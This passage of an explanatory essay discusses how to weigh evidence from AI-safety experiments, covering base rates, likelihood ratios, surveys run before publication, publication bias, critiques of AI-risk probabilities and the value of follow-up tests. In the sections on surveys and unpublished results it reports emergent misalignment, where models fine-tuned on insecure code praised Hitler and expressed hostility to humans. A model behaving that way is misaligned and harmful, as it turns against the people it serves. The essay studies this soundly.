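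The bad behaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, and a base rate like this is a good place to start. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals that their own forecaster used, it ranked the cases almost as well as the forecaster did (0.785). But its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.206, which is worse than the roughly 0.17 it would have scored by answering "22%" every time. The base rate comes from multiple-choice tests after fine-tuning on small datasets, so it doesn't apply directly to other kinds of experiment.

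### Surveys before publication

A survey can record what researchers expected before they knew a result. The discoverers of emergent misalignment ran one before publishing. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the discoverers, calls the exercise "a little survey" and says he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect.

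After publication, many people wrote online that they had expected the result. The survey is good evidence against this claim for the group as a whole, though it doesn't establish what any one of them had believed. One critic, told about the survey, said he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. Another had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which was correct but much less specific than the actual result.

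However, you can't tell from surprise alone which way to change your mind. Suppose researchers had given a result a 5% chance on average. If those who accept a risk claim and those who reject it both said 5%, the ratio of their estimates is 1 and the result is no evidence about the claim. If the first group said 20% and the second 3.3%, the ratio is 6 and the result supports the claim. A survey meant to measure evidence should therefore ask people what they would expect if the claim were true and, separately, if it were false.

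People may not even agree on whether a result should make them more or less worried. Emergent misalignment looks like bad news because a small amount of bad training can spoil a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to be lethal, hadn't predicted the effect but called it "possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if training on bad code makes a model bad in general, then its good qualities must be linked, and people may be able to use AI safely for longer. He described this as extremely speculative. Both readings are coherent because they concern different claims, so people need to write down which claim they mean before they can estimate a likelihood ratio for it.

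### The record of earlier extrapolations

Past attempts to predict large models' behavior from small ones give a rough idea of how far to trust the next attempt. Magnusson and colleagues' small models picked the better of two training datasets about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4 (0.8/0.2). This is generous for a toy experiment, because their small and large models shared a recipe and differed in size by less than a factor of seven. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against such predictions, since the earlier failures of much smaller models had suggested the opposite result.

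Records help most when they come from similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Giving a language model knowledge from earlier experiments improved its predictions of new ones in the same setting, and could help more than switching models. Results from weaker models are not enough by themselves. In Chen, Lee and colleagues' tests, forecasters shown how weaker models behaved after training on the same data still did worse than the purpose-built forecaster, which read the data closely instead.

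### Results that nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result than a dull one, and readers are more likely to hear about it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that someone would report such a result, which can be much higher than the chance that any one experiment would produce it.

Suppose an experiment has a 0.3 chance of a striking result if a claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. If one group announces the experiment in advance and gets the result, the ratio is 6 and 10% becomes 40%. Now suppose ten groups try independently, and the reader learns only that at least one succeeded. The ratio becomes

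$$\frac{1-0.7^{10}}{1-0.95^{10}}\approx\frac{0.97}{0.40}\approx 2.4$$

and 10% becomes only 21%. With twenty groups it becomes 15%. The published experiment is equally well done in each case. What has changed is the number of failures that nobody sees, which a reader usually can't find out.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment while working on another project. They had trained models on insecure code to find out whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the ratings were surprisingly low, so they investigated. Following up an unexpected result is good science, but it means nobody had specified the test in advance. The later experiments by other groups are better evidence in this respect, because those groups knew what they were looking for and a failure to find it would also have been worth reporting.

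Selection for striking results does little to weaken a claim that something can happen, because such a claim needs only one reproducible example. It does matter for claims about how common or likely a behaviour is. It affects the evidence on both sides, since a spectacular failure of reasoning also gets more attention than a routine success.

### The objection that the numbers are made up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a strong version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events or on a trusted theory, as with asteroid impacts. They argue that forecasters have neither for human extinction through AI, so the numbers are guesses that look like measurements. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts (12%) was at least 100 times a low estimate among experienced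 forecasters.

We also can't identify the best forecasters by their records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which is better.

The objection is convincing for the starting probability of a catastrophe. It applies less to the likelihood ratio of an experiment, because controls and earlier extrapolations provide evidence about the ratio, and researchers can check predictions about experiments within months. People can also agree on a ratio without agreeing on where to start, which is useful because their starting points are so far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants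 spent eight weeks on their disagreement in 2023. They ended with median probabilities of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. If both groups accepted a ratio of 1.5 for some new result, they would move to 0.18% and 27%, and would still disagree almost as much as before.

A defender of such numbers can reply that they reveal disagreements that words would hide. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may mean 1% and 50%. In the same project, the numbers also helped to locate the dispute. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in the real world would move them more than theory, while the concerned group's most important questions were mostly about alignment research. Even so, the answer to one of the best questions that could be settled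 by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, and a single toy-task paper is unlikely to close more.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating probabilities makes people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. This argument is stronger for predictions about next year's experiments than for predictions about extinction, because nobody would be left to score a prediction if extinction happened.

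A single probability can also leave out how much of a belief is ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Someone judging only by the visible sides would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against, and treating the remainder as ignorance. The reader's 10% might mean 10% for and 90% against, or 0.1% for, 0.9% against and 99% unknown. Both give odds of 1 to 9, but only the second is a strong reason to look for more evidence before deciding anything.

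### What a small change can justify

Whether to act on a claim depends on the costs and benefits of acting as well as on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a developer could add a safeguard for $3 million, and that it would prevent a loss of $10 million if the claim about limits is true. The safeguard is worth buying only if the probability that the claim is true is above 30%. The toy result raises that probability from 10% to 14%, so the developer shouldn't buy the safeguard yet.

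A test on a larger, realistic model could change that. Given the toy result, the earlier numbers imply a two-in-three chance that this test shows the effect if the claim is true (0.6/0.9) and a one-in-six chance if it is false (0.1/0.6). If the test shows the effect, the probability that the claim is true rises to 40% and the safeguard becomes worth buying, with an expected gain of $1 million. The overall chance of that result is 24%, so the developer should be willing to pay up to about $240,000 for the test. Without the toy result, starting from 10%, the same test would have been worth only about $17,000. The toy result moved the probability by only 4 percentage points, but it raised the value of the test this much because the example puts the developer near the point where the decision changes.

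If the possible loss were $100 million instead, the safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above 3%. The developer should then have bought it before reading the toy paper, so the paper doesn't change the decision. People can therefore support strong precautions while agreeing that a particular experiment is weak evidence. They should give their actual reasons and not present the experiment as one of them.

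A good follow-up has an uncertain outcome that would change a decision. A fifth copy of the same toy task usually has a predictable result and leaves decisions as they were. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, points out that a researcher who can predict a result can save the compute for experiments with uncertain outcomes. *Conditional Trees* reports that interviews with experts produced forecasting questions about AI risk that were, on average, nine times as informative as popular ones on two forecasting platforms.

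Headlines and laws need stronger evidence than a decision to run an inexpensive test. Most readers of a headline will never see the conditions of the experiment, so the headline has to be accurate without them. A law burdens people who may not share the lawmakers' starting probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe those people an explanation they can examine. A rise from 10% to 14% on one toy result is a poor explanation for a burdensome restriction, though it could be a reasonable one for funding the larger test.

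The same distinction helps in writing about real experiments. An accurate summary of the 2023 study of lines and waves might read: "A transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on lines and waves but never on their sums, made erratic predictions on some of those sums. This is a reason to test whether language models have similar trouble combining what they have learned. It is only very weak evidence that they do, and almost no evidence about how dangerous they are."
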